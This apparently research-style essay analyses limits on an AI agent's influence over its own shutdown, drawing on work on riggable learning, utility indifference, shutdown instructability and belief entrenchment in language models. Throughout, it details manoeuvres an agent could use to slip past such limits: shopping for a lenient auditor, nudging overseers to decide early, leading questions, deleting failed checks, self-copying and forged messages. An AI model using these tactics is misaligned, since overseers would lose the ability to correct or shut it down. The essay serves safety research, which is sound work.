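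The first commenter also worried about agents whose priors rule out influence that is possible. Such an agent may make strange assumptions about the world, which could lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour. The commenter had not found a simple example that made this clear. The twelve impossible environments give some idea of how strange the assumptions can be, although the assumptions don't change the agent's behaviour in that case. The commenter would rather have started with constraints on the environment itself, and with a model that separates the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

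Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance. This is awkward for a shutdown-influence limit, because overseers would presumably want to correct the agent's estimates when they noticed a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

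Finding a good compromise may be hard. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied people whose reward functions change over time, partly because of what an AI does. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob's original values give this a reward of −100, but once he believes the theories, he values each further one at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will get him to believe the theories if the interaction lasts more than two steps.

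"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for an AI system that can influence people's reward functions, and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. One objective requires the system to let people's reward functions develop as they would have without it. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under that objective is to do nothing.

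### From reward functions to a credence about shutdown

Now suppose the overseers appoint two auditors to judge how likely it is that action X, archiving the old logs, will change their decision. The agent must adopt the estimate of the first auditor it asks. It knows from their past reports that one will say 3% and the other 20%. It asks the one who will say 3%, so its credence becomes 3% and the 5% limit permits X. The agent has chosen its own credence through its choice of auditor, just as the child with disagreeing parents chose a career.

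The other riggable behaviour in the gridworld could occur here too. The agent would visit the lenient auditor even if it already knew the answer, because only the visit gives it permission. It would ask neither auditor if both would say 20% and the rule kept its credence at 4% until it asked one.

A riggable process does no harm if the agent has nothing to gain from the result, as when both careers pay the same and both parents are equally close. The relabelling theorem shows only that some other set of payoffs would make rigging harmful. Under a shutdown limit, the payoffs already do, because a lower credence can only give the agent more options. An agent that wants to do X therefore always gains by lowering its credence.

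An agent that followed Bayes' rule could not use this trick. If it already knew what the lenient auditor would say, hearing the answer would not change its credence. Preferences are harder to learn this way because, according to *Learning and manipulating learning*, facts about the world don't establish what people prefer unless somebody adds a rule that connects the two. But whether X would change the overseers' decision is a factual question, so the agent can have an ordinary posterior about it. Designers might still choose a rule based on auditors if they trusted people's judgement more than the agent's.

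As long as the agent's tests don't affect whether X would change the decision, its ordinary posterior is an uninfluenceable learning process. We assign a probability of 1 to every environment in which X would change the decision and 0 to every other environment. The agent that stopped reading after 527 files and the one that left the calendar closed therefore had uninfluenceable credences, so requiring unriggability would not have prevented what either agent did.

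Unriggability is also too weak to guarantee the 5% cap on wrong permissions. Suppose X would change the decision in 10% of situations. A thorough auditor always finds the truth and reports 0% or 100%. A lazy auditor draws one of 19 tickets at random, of which 18 are marked "5%" and one is marked "100%". Both auditors' estimates average 10%, so a rule of believing whichever auditor is asked first is unriggable.

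An agent that only wants permission will ask the lazy auditor, who grants it 94.7% of the time, rather than the thorough one, who grants it 90% of the time. The tickets are unrelated to the logs, so X changes the decision in a tenth of the cases where the agent gets permission. That is 9.5% of all situations, nearly twice the cap. The cap relied on calibration, which Bayes' rule guarantees under the agent's own prior. An unriggable rule need not be calibrated, because it only has to keep the average credence constant.

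The partial converse also needs care, because its construction uses weights of 3/2 and −1/2. A reward function of 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor is valid, but nobody can have a credence of 150% or −50%. For a yes-or-no claim, another construction avoids such weights. It uses a hidden fact whose prior probability equals the agent's starting credence, and sets the probability of each observation by Kamenica and Gentzkow's formula for building a test with chosen posteriors. The observation probabilities are valid and add up to 1 because in an unriggable process the later credences average out to the earlier one. An agent that used Bayes' rule to update its credence in the hidden fact would have exactly the same credences as the original process.

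So every unriggable credence is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one, but the hidden fact need not be the fact that matters. It plays the same role as the ghost in the parent example. For the lazy auditor, the construction treats the tickets as evidence about a fact unrelated to the logs or the overseers. The agent can count as learning about that fact while learning nothing about whether X would change the decision.

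The result about sacrificing reward doesn't carry over to an agent under a shutdown limit, even if the agent computes its posterior honestly. The proof requires value to be linear in the probabilities, so that an agent that assigns 30% probability to a reward function counts 30% of that function's score. Under a shutdown limit, value drops suddenly at a credence of 5%, so the average value across several credences may differ from the value of their average.

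Suppose the agent doesn't care whether it changes the overseers' decision, and reading 527 files slightly reduces its utility. If it archived the logs immediately, it would get the full value of X whether or not they contained a marked entry. If it reads the files first, it gets slightly less than that value when it finds nothing, and a small loss with no gain when it finds the entry. Reading first is worse for the agent in every outcome, but it still reads first because the limit forbids archiving the logs at a credence of 10%.

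The overseers may be glad that the agent has to give something up, since the limit exists partly to make it do so. But the limit also makes the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. In the gridworld, an agent that gave something up to ask a pointless question had a riggable learning process. Under a shutdown limit, an agent might give something up for a check that seems just as pointless, even though its credence is entirely unriggable.

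## When the agent's actions change the fact it is estimating

An agent's ordinary credence is unriggable only if its tests don't change the facts it is estimating. Whether action X would change the overseers' decision depends partly on how they make that decision, and the agent can change how they make it before doing X. Its credence that X would change the decision may then fall below 5% because this has become less likely to be true, not because the agent has learned anything new.

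### What counts as influencing the decision

An action X influences shutdown if taking it would cause the overseers to make a different decision from the one they would make in the same situation if the agent took some default action instead.

shutdown influence of X = P(decision after X differs from decision after the default)

An action can change the overseers' decisions without changing the overall chance of shutdown. For example, archiving the old logs might hide a reason for shutdown in 5% of cases and a reassurance that would have prevented shutdown in another 5%. The overall chance of shutdown would stay the same, but the overseers would decide differently in 10% of cases.

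Soares and colleagues use the overall chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. In their model, a manipulative action raises or lowers that chance compared with a default action. They warn that this is not a definition of manipulation. For example, few people would call it manipulation if an agent took extra care to make sure a new subagent obeyed shutdown commands, and the programmers became less likely to press the button as a result.

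The comparison also needs a default, as do methods for limiting the side effects of AI systems. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes two common defaults. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at only the latest step. A shutdown limit that compares doing X with declining to do X uses a stepwise default.

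According to the paper, neither baseline always represents a safe policy. If the overseers expect a status report every evening and would shut the agent down without one, sending the report changes their decision compared with silence. A limit with silence as its default would therefore forbid an ordinary report.

### Persuading the overseers to decide early

Suppose the overseers plan to read the old logs and decide on Friday whether to shut the agent down. In 100 of 1,000 situations like this one, the logs record a fault that would lead the overseers to shut it down. In the other 900, they would leave it on. If the agent archived the logs on Wednesday, the overseers would decide without them and leave the agent on every time. Archiving the logs would therefore change the decision in 10% of situations, so the limit forbids it.

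On Monday, the agent suggests that the overseers settle the question on Tuesday, using a weekly summary that doesn't mention the fault. It doesn't argue for either outcome. The overseers agree and decide to leave the agent on. There is a one-in-five chance that they will reopen the question on Friday and read the logs, whether or not the logs record a fault. X would now change the decision in only 20 of 1,000 situations, so the agent's credence falls from 10% to 2% and the limit permits X.

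The agent updates honestly and its new credence is correct, because the overseers now depend less on the logs. But Monday's suggestion has already kept the agent running in 80 of the 100 situations with a fault, and archiving the logs on Wednesday does the same in the other 20. Together the two acts change the decision in all 100 situations, just as archiving the logs would have done without the suggestion.

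A limit that applied to every action would forbid the suggestion too, since it has an 8% chance of changing the decision. But the agent could make the same change in two steps. It might first suggest that the overseers skip the logs if the summary looks clear, which lowers the chance that they read the logs from 100% to 60%. It might then suggest that they decide early, which lowers the chance to 20%. Each suggestion changes the decision in 4% of situations, and archiving the logs changes it in the last 2%, so a 5% limit would allow all three actions.

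Measuring from the start would prevent this. If the default is what the overseers would have decided had the agent never raised the subject, the second suggestion brings the total to 8%, and the limit forbids it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) recommends a default applied from the start for a similar reason. Designers often supplement a stepwise default with forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, to penalise actions for their delayed effects. But if the task requires an action with a harmful delayed effect, the agent has no incentive to undo that effect afterwards.

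*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that an agent can undermine every impact measure that uses a stepwise default by first building a subagent. In the shutdown case, the subagent might be a program that sends the overseers a letter every day. Once it is running, it will keep sending letters no matter what the agent does next, so the letters count as part of the default and none of the agent's later actions seems to have any influence.

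But a default applied from the start creates other problems. Declining to act no longer guarantees that the agent complies, because its earlier actions may already have taken it over the limit. The agent may also have a reason to reverse its own effects, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the overseers decide to shut the agent down because of its careless work, but would have left it on if it had done nothing. Talking them out of the shutdown would bring their decision back to the default, so the manipulation would count as a reduction in influence.

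### Each plan has its own average

The fall from 10% to 2% might look like a violation of conservation of expected evidence, since the agent could have predicted it. But the figure of 10% assumed that the agent would leave the timetable alone. If it had already settled on making the suggestion, its credence that archiving the logs on Wednesday would change the decision would have been 2% from the beginning. Let H be that claim. For any plan,

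P(H given the plan) = the sum, over results, of P(H given the result and the plan) × P(result given the plan)

The average is 10% if the agent plans to leave the timetable alone and 2% if it plans to make the suggestion. Further tests that don't change the facts don't shift either average. But the theorem doesn't require the two averages to be equal, so the agent can choose between them by choosing a plan.

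Armstrong's work on reward learning sometimes uses "conservation of expected evidence" for a stronger requirement than the ordinary theorem. *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020) uses the term to mean that the expected result is the same under any two policies, which is what unriggability requires. The early suggestion satisfies the ordinary theorem but violates this requirement.

It is also unclear what credence the agent should have before it chooses a plan. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that somebody has flipped and left on a rock. You can visit the coin in an hour, and you want to know whether it will show heads an hour after that. Starting at 50% and updating on what you see seems reasonable, except that you can also turn the coin over during your visit. According to the post, such events have no well-defined probability for somebody who might set the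 coin. If the agent thought it was equally likely to make the suggestion or keep quiet, it could put its credence in H at 6%, but it could then lower that to 2% just by deciding to make the suggestion.

### Questions that change their own answers

The agent may also change the fact by asking about it. Suppose the overseers still plan to decide on Friday, and there is a 10% chance that they will open the old logs first. Reading the logs would change anybody's decision. If the agent asks neutrally whether they plan to open the logs, they say yes in 100 of 1,000 situations and no in 900. The agent's credence that archiving the logs would change the decision then goes to 100% or zero, but its average is still 10%.

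Now suppose the agent asks, "You won't need the old logs, will you?" The question dissuades the overseers in 60 of the 100 situations in which they would have opened the logs. They sincerely say that they will need the logs in 40 situations and that they won't in 960. The agent gets permission 96% of the time instead of 90%, and its average credence falls to 4%, because the question has changed the overseers' decision in 6% of situations.

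Comparing the two averages shows what the question did only because its effects all went in the same direction. If the question had also prompted the overseers to open the logs in 60 other situations, the average would have stayed at 10%, even though the question would have changed twice as many decisions.

Armstrong describes extreme versions of this problem in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*. An AI has to learn from people's answers which of two goals is correct, and the two answers are equally likely. It could decline to ask, ask casually or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that works out what people are about to say and rewires them to say the opposite.

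The expected answer is the same in all five cases. Random rewiring produces each answer half the time. Reversing the answers swaps two equally likely answers, so the split is still 50–50. The three ways of asking or not asking differ only in how much the AI is likely to learn, but with the robots it no longer learns what people would have told it.

The symmetry depends on starting at 50%. Reversing every answer about the logs would raise the agent's average credence from 10% to 90%. But the agent could keep the average at 10% by reversing only some of the answers. Suppose its disk is nearly full in 500 of the 1,000 situations, and it cares about archiving the logs only in those. Without interference, the overseers would open the logs in 50 situations with a nearly full disk and 50 with plenty of space. The agent finds out which situation it is in and what the overseers plan to do. It talks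 them out of opening the logs in the 50 situations with a nearly full disk, and into opening them in 50 more with plenty of space.

Archiving the logs would still change the decision in 100 of 1,000 situations. But the agent now has permission in all 500 situations where it wants it, instead of 450, and it has altered the decision in 100 situations in the process. This exchange would violate Armstrong's stricter rule, which requires the average to stay the same given any fact, because the agent's average credence given a full disk has fallen from 10% to zero.

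### Managing the news

An agent can also choose an action for what it would indicate about the shutdown button, apart from what it would cause. Decision theorists call this "managing the news". Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that under evidential decision theory you should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, while under causal decision theory you should choose the act you expect to improve the world most. Defenders of the causal theory complain that the evidential theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make things worse. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that the standard evidential theory also leads people to make decisions they can foresee regretting, while the standard causal theory does not.

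The problem came up in work on a shutdown design called utility indifference. If the programmers press the shutdown button, the agent receives compensating utility that makes shutdown worth as much to it as it expected to get if nobody pressed the button. This is meant to remove any reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

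In their example, a coin flip is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, an unpressed button gives it no information about the coin, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value given an unpressed button is therefore 10, so the agent builds the arm even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

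The same reasoning could be dangerous outside the example. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to a destructive act whenever it gets bad news, so that the programmers will press the button for it. If it expected them to shut it down after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change how they react. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, because the agent would consider what would happen if the button stayed unpressed without treating the unpressed button as evidence about the coin.

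A shutdown limit that measured influence by correlation would have a similar weakness. Suppose the overseers have a 20% chance of shutting the agent down in a busy week and a 12% chance in a quiet one. Archiving the logs in a busy week hides enough problems to lower the chance to 12%. If the agent archives them in every busy week and never in a quiet one, the chance of shutdown is 12% in both kinds of week. Archiving is then no evidence about shutdown, even though it changes the decision in at least 8% of busy weeks. The causal definition avoids this because it compares what would happen in the same week with and without archiving.

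### Keeping the total chance of shutdown constant

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that manipulates the shutdown button without making a press more or less likely overall. The post starts from what designers want, which is an agent that works to get better outcomes while the button is unpressed but never gives anything up to have the button pressed or left alone.

These two demands are hard to combine. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which the button is not pressed, and let B be one in which it is. The agent should prefer A2 to A1. But if it were indifferent between B and each of them, it would have to be indifferent between A1 and A2. So it needs incomplete preferences, meaning that it has no preference between B and either A1 or A2 but doesn't count B as equally good as either.

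Such an agent can still gain from manipulation. Suppose that, without manipulation, it would end up with A1 in 400 of 1,000 situations, A2 in 300 and B in 300. It arranges for the button to be pressed in 100 of the A1 situations, turning them into B. It also prevents the press in 100 of the original B situations, turning them into A2.

| | A1 (unpressed) | A2 (unpressed) | B (pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|
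| Without manipulation | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| With manipulation | 300 | 400 | 300 |

The button is pressed in 30% of situations either way, so the agent has only exchanged A1 for A2, which it prefers. But it has overridden the people's choice in 200 situations. The post calls this effect "trammelling", a word from Sami Petersen's work on agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent, if it plans ahead, can end up acting as if its preferences were complete.

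One commenter asked why this is bad if the total chance of a press stays the same. Another replied that the button exists so that people can choose when to press it. Pressing it when they don't want it pressed is bad, and so is preventing a press they do want, even if the two happen equally often. This seems right, and it is a good reason for a shutdown limit to count changed decisions instead of changes in the total chance of a press. Counted that way, the manipulation above has an influence of 20%, four times the limit.

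But overseers can't measure this kind of influence from how often they press the button. If they would press it in 30% of situations with X and 30% without X, then X might change none of their decisions or as many as 60%. In the 60% case, X causes a press in 30% of situations and prevents one in a different 30%. Repeated trials can show how often overseers press the button with and without X, but not how often X changes their decision, so the agent or its designers need a causal model of how overseers make each decision.

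Thornley replied that trammelling would not undermine the earlier version of the proposal to train agents without preferences about when they shut down. Trammelling can create a preference where the agent had none, but it can't reverse one that the agent already has. Resisting shutdown uses up resources, so Thornley's agent already prefers not to resist. This answer depends on manipulation also using up resources. Suggesting an early decision uses almost none, and might even save the agent time.

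Manipulation can also be hard to tell from good work. A commenter imagined an AI that makes money for its owner by persuading the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The AI may be doing its job, or it may be bribing its owner not to shut it down. Another commenter proposed looking inside the AI to see whether it had considered the plan's effect on the shutdown button and counted that effect in the plan's favour. The first commenter replied that intentions are hard to judge even in people, since a revolutionary may sincerely want only justice and still end up in power.

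### A formal model of appropriate influence

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define unwanted influence by its results, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked.

The model has five steps. The agent makes a first decision, the human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. The agent and any subagents then shut down or continue, and the human ends up with some level of utility, where zero counts as neutral. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

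- Obedience means that the agent would be certain to shut down if the human requested it.
- Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down, given the information the human has.
- Caution means that the human's expected utility would be at least zero if the agent were shut down.

Caution is required because an agent might make itself indispensable. If shutting it down would cause a disaster, even a vigilant human might let it keep running.

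The three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient agent then shuts down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance are together equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the human would do at least as well with the agent as with shutdown, even after any change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. The conditions are so strict because, if the agent might disobey or the human might fail to be vigilant, the human would lose out under some values.

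An agent can fail these conditions without wanting to influence the button. In one example, the human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and will ask for it when they want it unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation also raises the agent's task reward, so a utility-indifferent agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request it receives. The manipulated human sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they want it, and their expected utility is −1/4. Causal indifference, a design that treats the request as something the agent can't affect, leads to the same result. A limit on influence could forbid this manipulation because it counts effects on the decision whatever the agent's reason for acting.

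Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good for them. They say a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information. But under their formal condition, the human's request is judged by the information the human has, which the agent may have reduced.

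In the early-decision example, suppose letting the agent continue is worth 1 to the overseers if there is no fault and −2 if there is one, and shutdown is worth 0. With a 10% chance of a fault, overseers who haven't read the logs have an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 if they let the agent continue, so they can be vigilant without requesting shutdown. If they had read the logs on Friday, they would have shut the agent down whenever there was a fault, for an expected utility of 0.9. An agent that persuades them to decide early and then archives the logs can therefore meet all three conditions and still lower their expected utility by 0.2. If continuing with a fault were worth −10, the expected utility of continuing would be −0.1, and vigilant overseers would have to request shutdown even without the logs.

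A shutdown limit is stricter about this manoeuvre, but it also forbids influence that Carey and Everitt would welcome. If silence were the default, the limit would forbid an agent that discovered the fault from reporting it, because the report would probably change the overseers' decision. Under the vigilance condition, the agent could report the fault, and might have to if the overseers would otherwise not request a shutdown they needed.

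The limit has a practical advantage, though. To estimate its influence, the agent needs to predict what the overseers will decide, but it doesn't need to know what they ought to decide. Vigilance and caution, by contrast, both depend on what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to their three conditions, but concede that applying it directly would require the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it instead.

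### What an unriggability condition catches

A simple test for rigging compares the average result when the agent leaves things alone with the average after a particular manoeuvre. The first three rows below concern the agent's credence that archiving the logs would change the decision, and the last two the chance that somebody or something presses the button. The mechanical arm example assumes that the programmers would never have pressed the button themselves.

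| Manoeuvre | Average if the agent leaves things alone | Average after the manoeuvre | Decisions the manoeuvre changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting an early decision | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Asking a leading question | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Exchanging the situations in which the overseers open the logs | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Building an arm that presses the button on tails | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Exchanging A1 for A2 | 30% | 30% | 20% |

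The test catches the early decision, the leading question and the arm. It misses both exchanges because their effects on decisions cancel out.

Unriggability is a stronger condition than passing this test, because it covers every policy the agent could follow. An agent that can talk the overseers out of opening the logs in 50 situations and into opening them in 50 others could also do only the former. Its average credence would then fall to 5%, so the learning process is riggable even if the agent never does this. A process that allows manipulation can be unriggable only if every change the agent can make happens to leave the average unchanged, as in the chess game that Armstrong and colleagues describe, where the agent can only swap both reward functions at once.

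This makes the full condition almost impossible to meet for an estimate of shutdown influence. An agent that can talk to its overseers can usually make them rely a little more or less on a particular record. Even writing unusually clear summaries makes the old logs matter less, and so changes the agent's average credence about archiving them. Designers could restrict the comparison to policies they expect the agent to follow, but would miss the balanced exchanges again. They could also have the agent estimate something its actions can't change, such as whether archiving the logs would have altered the decision under the original timetable. The answer would then stay at 10% whatever the agent suggested on Monday.

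## When an agent's credences break the conservation law

Honest testing of a fixed fact leaves an agent's average credence unchanged only if the agent keeps its evidence, has countably additive probabilities and can tell what its evidence is. If any of these fails, the agent may be able to predict that a test will lower its credence, and the 5% cap on wrong permissions no longer holds.

### Throwing away a failed check

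Suppose the agent has a program that simulates how the overseers would decide with and without the old logs. Each run has a 75% chance of reporting no difference if archiving the logs is harmless, and a 30% chance if archiving them would change the decision. In either case, the runs are independent of each other.

The agent starts with a credence of 10% that archiving the logs would change the decision. In 1,000 situations like this one, archiving would therefore change the decision in 100. The first run of the program reports no difference in 30 of those 100 and in 675 of the other 900. If the agent sees that report, its credence falls to 30/705, or about 4.3%, and the limit permits archiving. If the run reports a difference, its credence rises to 70/295, or about 24%. The agent may then run the program again, but a second report of no difference would only bring its credence back to about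 11%, because the two results nearly cancel out.

Now suppose the agent deletes the record of every run that reports a difference, then starts again as if it had never used the program. Eventually a run reports no difference, after an average of 1.3 runs if archiving is harmless and 3.3 if it isn't. The agent could have predicted from the start that it would end up with a single record reporting no difference and a credence of 4.3%. It archives the logs in all 1,000 situations and changes the decision in 100 of them, twice what the cap allows.

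This works only if the agent forgets or ignores its habit of deleting bad results. If it remembers the habit, it knows it would have ended up with one reassuring record whatever the truth was, so the record is no evidence either way and the agent's credence should stay at 10%.

It matters a lot whether the loss depends on what the records contain. An agent that lost every result, good or bad, would return to 10%, and the limit would still forbid archiving. But after bad news, an agent has a reason to want even this kind of loss. For example, the agent that had permission to restart a server at a credence of 4% would lose that permission if it found a review in the overseers' calendar, and would regain it if it then forgot everything it had read that day.

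AI agents built on language models routinely lose records. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software may replace older messages with a summary, which the model itself may write. A summary such as "ran the simulation, no difference found" leaves out any earlier runs that went the other way. An agent that habitually summarises what worked and skips what failed could fool itself this way without intending to.

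### Matching beliefs to the evidence that remains

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues against the popular principle that rational people match their beliefs to their current evidence. People who follow this principle can become more confident in something they want to be true by arranging for their own evidence to get worse.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. Somebody opens the red chest in front of you on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, they replace your memory of it overnight with a false memory of an empty chest. You know all this in advance. Suppose also that genuine memories count as evidence and false ones don't.

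If the treasure is in the blue chest, by Wednesday you genuinely remember two empty chests, so you are confident it is in the blue one. If it is in the red chest, your only genuine memory is of the empty green one, which leaves red and blue, so your credence in blue is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if the treasure is in the green chest. Your credence in blue rises from 1/3 in every case, to about 2/3 on average. If you were worried about a lump in your neck, you could have somebody put the treasure in the blue chest exactly when the lump was benign, and you would be sure to feel less worried by Wednesday.

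Schwarz's solution is to stay at 1/3. You know you can't carry what you see forward to Wednesday, so you should update as if you were learning nothing. The agent that remembers its habit of deleting bad results should reason the same way.

In another case, which involves no forgetting, the worried person has somebody build 100 exact copies of them, all with benign lumps. If the person then thinks they are equally likely to be any of the 101 people, they become almost certain that their own lump is benign. Schwarz thinks they should remain confident that they are the original, because they have learned nothing they would have considered relevant beforehand.

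Schwarz admits that most of these examples are far-fetched, but programs are easy to copy. Suppose the agent starts 100 copies of itself in test environments that it can't distinguish from its own, but where archiving the logs would not change a decision. If it then considers itself equally likely to be any of the 101 agents, its credence that archiving the logs in front of it would change a decision falls from 10% to about 0.1%. But if the original archives its logs, this is still as likely to change the overseers' decision as before.

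A defender of the principle could reply that these cases involve losing information, which naturally leaves people worse off. Schwarz answers that nothing in the copying case forces anyone to give up the earlier belief. Keeping that belief also seems safer for a shutdown limit. Copies that kept it would wrongly believe they were the original, but this mistake would only make them more cautious.

### Probability that goes missing on an endless list

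Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's result against foregone conclusions doesn't apply to an agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive. In the earlier example, reading a whole number from a record was certain to lower such an agent's credence from 10% to about 4.3%. If every whole number is equally likely in the cases where archiving the logs would change the decision, each number has a probability of zero in those cases, and reading any number lowers the credence to zero. The agent then always archives the logs, even though by its own prior this changes the decision in 10% of cases.

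The proof of conservation divides the prior among the possible results and then adds the shares up again, which fails here. For every n, there is zero probability that archiving would change the decision and the record shows n, so the shares add up to zero instead of the prior of 10%. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, analyses an example of this kind and calls the conclusion "seemingly paradoxical".

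### Agents unsure what their evidence is

Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* considers a person who wants to believe that their colleagues like them, whether or not they do. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the person can expect it, on average, to increase the support their evidence gives the claim. He asks whether anybody can deliberately set up such an inquiry without forgetting anything or reasoning badly.

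Choosing friendly sources doesn't justify more confidence, because the person knows how they chose them. Salow compares this person to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The juror expected one-sided evidence, so an ordinary prosecution case is no reason to become more confident of guilt. A surprisingly weak one might even be a reason to become less confident.

But some theories of evidence would make biased inquiry possible. On these theories, someone who looks at a red wall in normal light gets conclusive evidence that it is red. If the wall is really white and lit by a red lamp, they learn only that it looks red, and they can't tell that they lack the stronger evidence. Someone who hopes their colleagues like them could then ask a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if the colleagues do, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. They would get conclusive evidence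 that they were popular if the wall were painted, and their evidence would stay the same if it were only lit.

Salow then extends the scheme so that it always succeeds. If the person is popular, the friend provides a red wall and a real bird call. If not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of these to imitate, using either the lamp or a bird flute. Suppose the person's initial credence that they are popular is 50%. If both the wall and the bird call are genuine, the person learns that they are popular. If only the bird call is genuine, they can rule out the flute, which had a probability of 25%, so their credence rises to 50/75, or 67%. The same happens if only the wall is genuine.

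An agent could get permission in a similar way. Suppose an assistant knows whether archiving the logs would change the overseers' decision. If archiving wouldn't change it, the assistant passes on genuine messages from three people. If it would, the assistant forges one of the three messages, chosen at random. On the theories that Salow criticises, a genuine message could be conclusive evidence of who wrote it, but a forged one would not settle who wrote it.

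Archiving is harmless in 2,700 of 3,000 situations. In the other 300, the assistant forges one of the three messages, with each message forged in 100 situations. If the first message is a forgery, the agent knows that the other two are genuine but can't rule out that the first is genuine too. That leaves 100 situations in which archiving would change the decision and 2,700 in which it wouldn't, so the agent's credence that it would falls to 100/2,800, or 3.6%. If all three messages are genuine, its credence falls to zero. The limit therefore permits archiving in all 3,000 situations, and the agent changes the decision in 300 of them.

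Forged and genuine messages look the same to the agent, so it is hard to believe that reading them should have reassured it. Salow thinks such absurd results refute the theories, and instead proposes the access principle, which requires a person's evidence to settle exactly what that evidence includes and leaves out. Under this principle and some idealising assumptions, the possible bodies of evidence divide the possibilities into groups that don't overlap, and the ordinary proof of conservation works. In the message example, the groups overlap because the 2,700 harmless situations remain possible after every result, so they lower the agent's credence each time.

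Das's *The Value of Biased Information* shows that biased evidence can be worth refusing even when it is free and no limit applies. Suppose you are 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood, and you know that examining it will raise your credence to either 100% or about 99.5%, much as in the bird example. You can take either a certain payment of 0.9925 or a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both. Before examining the wall, you value the bet at 0.99 and prefer the certain payment. Afterwards, you would value the bet at about 0.995 or more and take it. You can foresee this mistake, so you would rather choose before you look.

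Another response keeps the theories of evidence and gives up Bayes' rule. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) accepts that people can't always tell what their evidence is, and proposes a different rule for them. It has the highest expected accuracy of the rules that such people could follow, and it agrees with Bayes' rule whenever they can tell what their evidence is. Salow objects that any such rule can block the trick only by sometimes forbidding people to become more confident in a claim when they are certain that their evidence for it has grown.

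Salow's own view also has a drawback, as Salow concedes. Rational people can presumably be wrong about almost anything, including whether one of their beliefs is true and so could be part of their evidence. Zendejas Medina (2023) observes in *Just as Planned* that two of the most influential arguments for Bayes' rule seem to rule out rational uncertainty about one's own evidence.

An agent's designers may not need to settle this dispute. They can define its evidence as the exact text it received and have it assign a separate probability to who wrote that text. The three messages would then leave the agent's credence at 10%. But the problem would return if the agent wrote "the overseers confirmed this" in its notes and later treated the note as certain. Das describes a similar failure, in which a person takes every red-looking wall as proof of a red wall, so their credence that the wall is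 red rises from 99% to 100% even when it is white.

### Predictable changes in language models' beliefs

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a language model's starting belief predicts how its belief will change as it reasons. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of earlier and later beliefs:

later belief − earlier belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

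The slope M is the covariance between the earlier belief and the change in belief, divided by the variance of the earlier belief. If beliefs form a martingale, M should be zero apart from chance. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on three kinds of question. The slopes below are averages for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step.

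| Source of the questions | What the model had to judge | Average slope per step |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Polymarket | Whether a future event would happen | 0.037 |
| OpenReview | Whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews | 0.086 |
| The forum r/ChangeMyView | Whether a disputed opinion was right | 0.103 |

At a slope of 0.103, a belief that starts at 80% gains about 6 percentage points more in one step than a belief that starts at 20%. The effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning.

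Each model worked under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, and an instruction to argue only for its existing view. Of the 54 resulting chain-of-thought settings, 51 had positive slopes, 48 of them statistically significant. Oddly, all three negative slopes came from models judging papers under the instruction to argue only for their existing view, which should have made them more stubborn. The instruction to consider being wrong hardly helped, with an average slope of 0.072 compared with 0.075 under no instruction.

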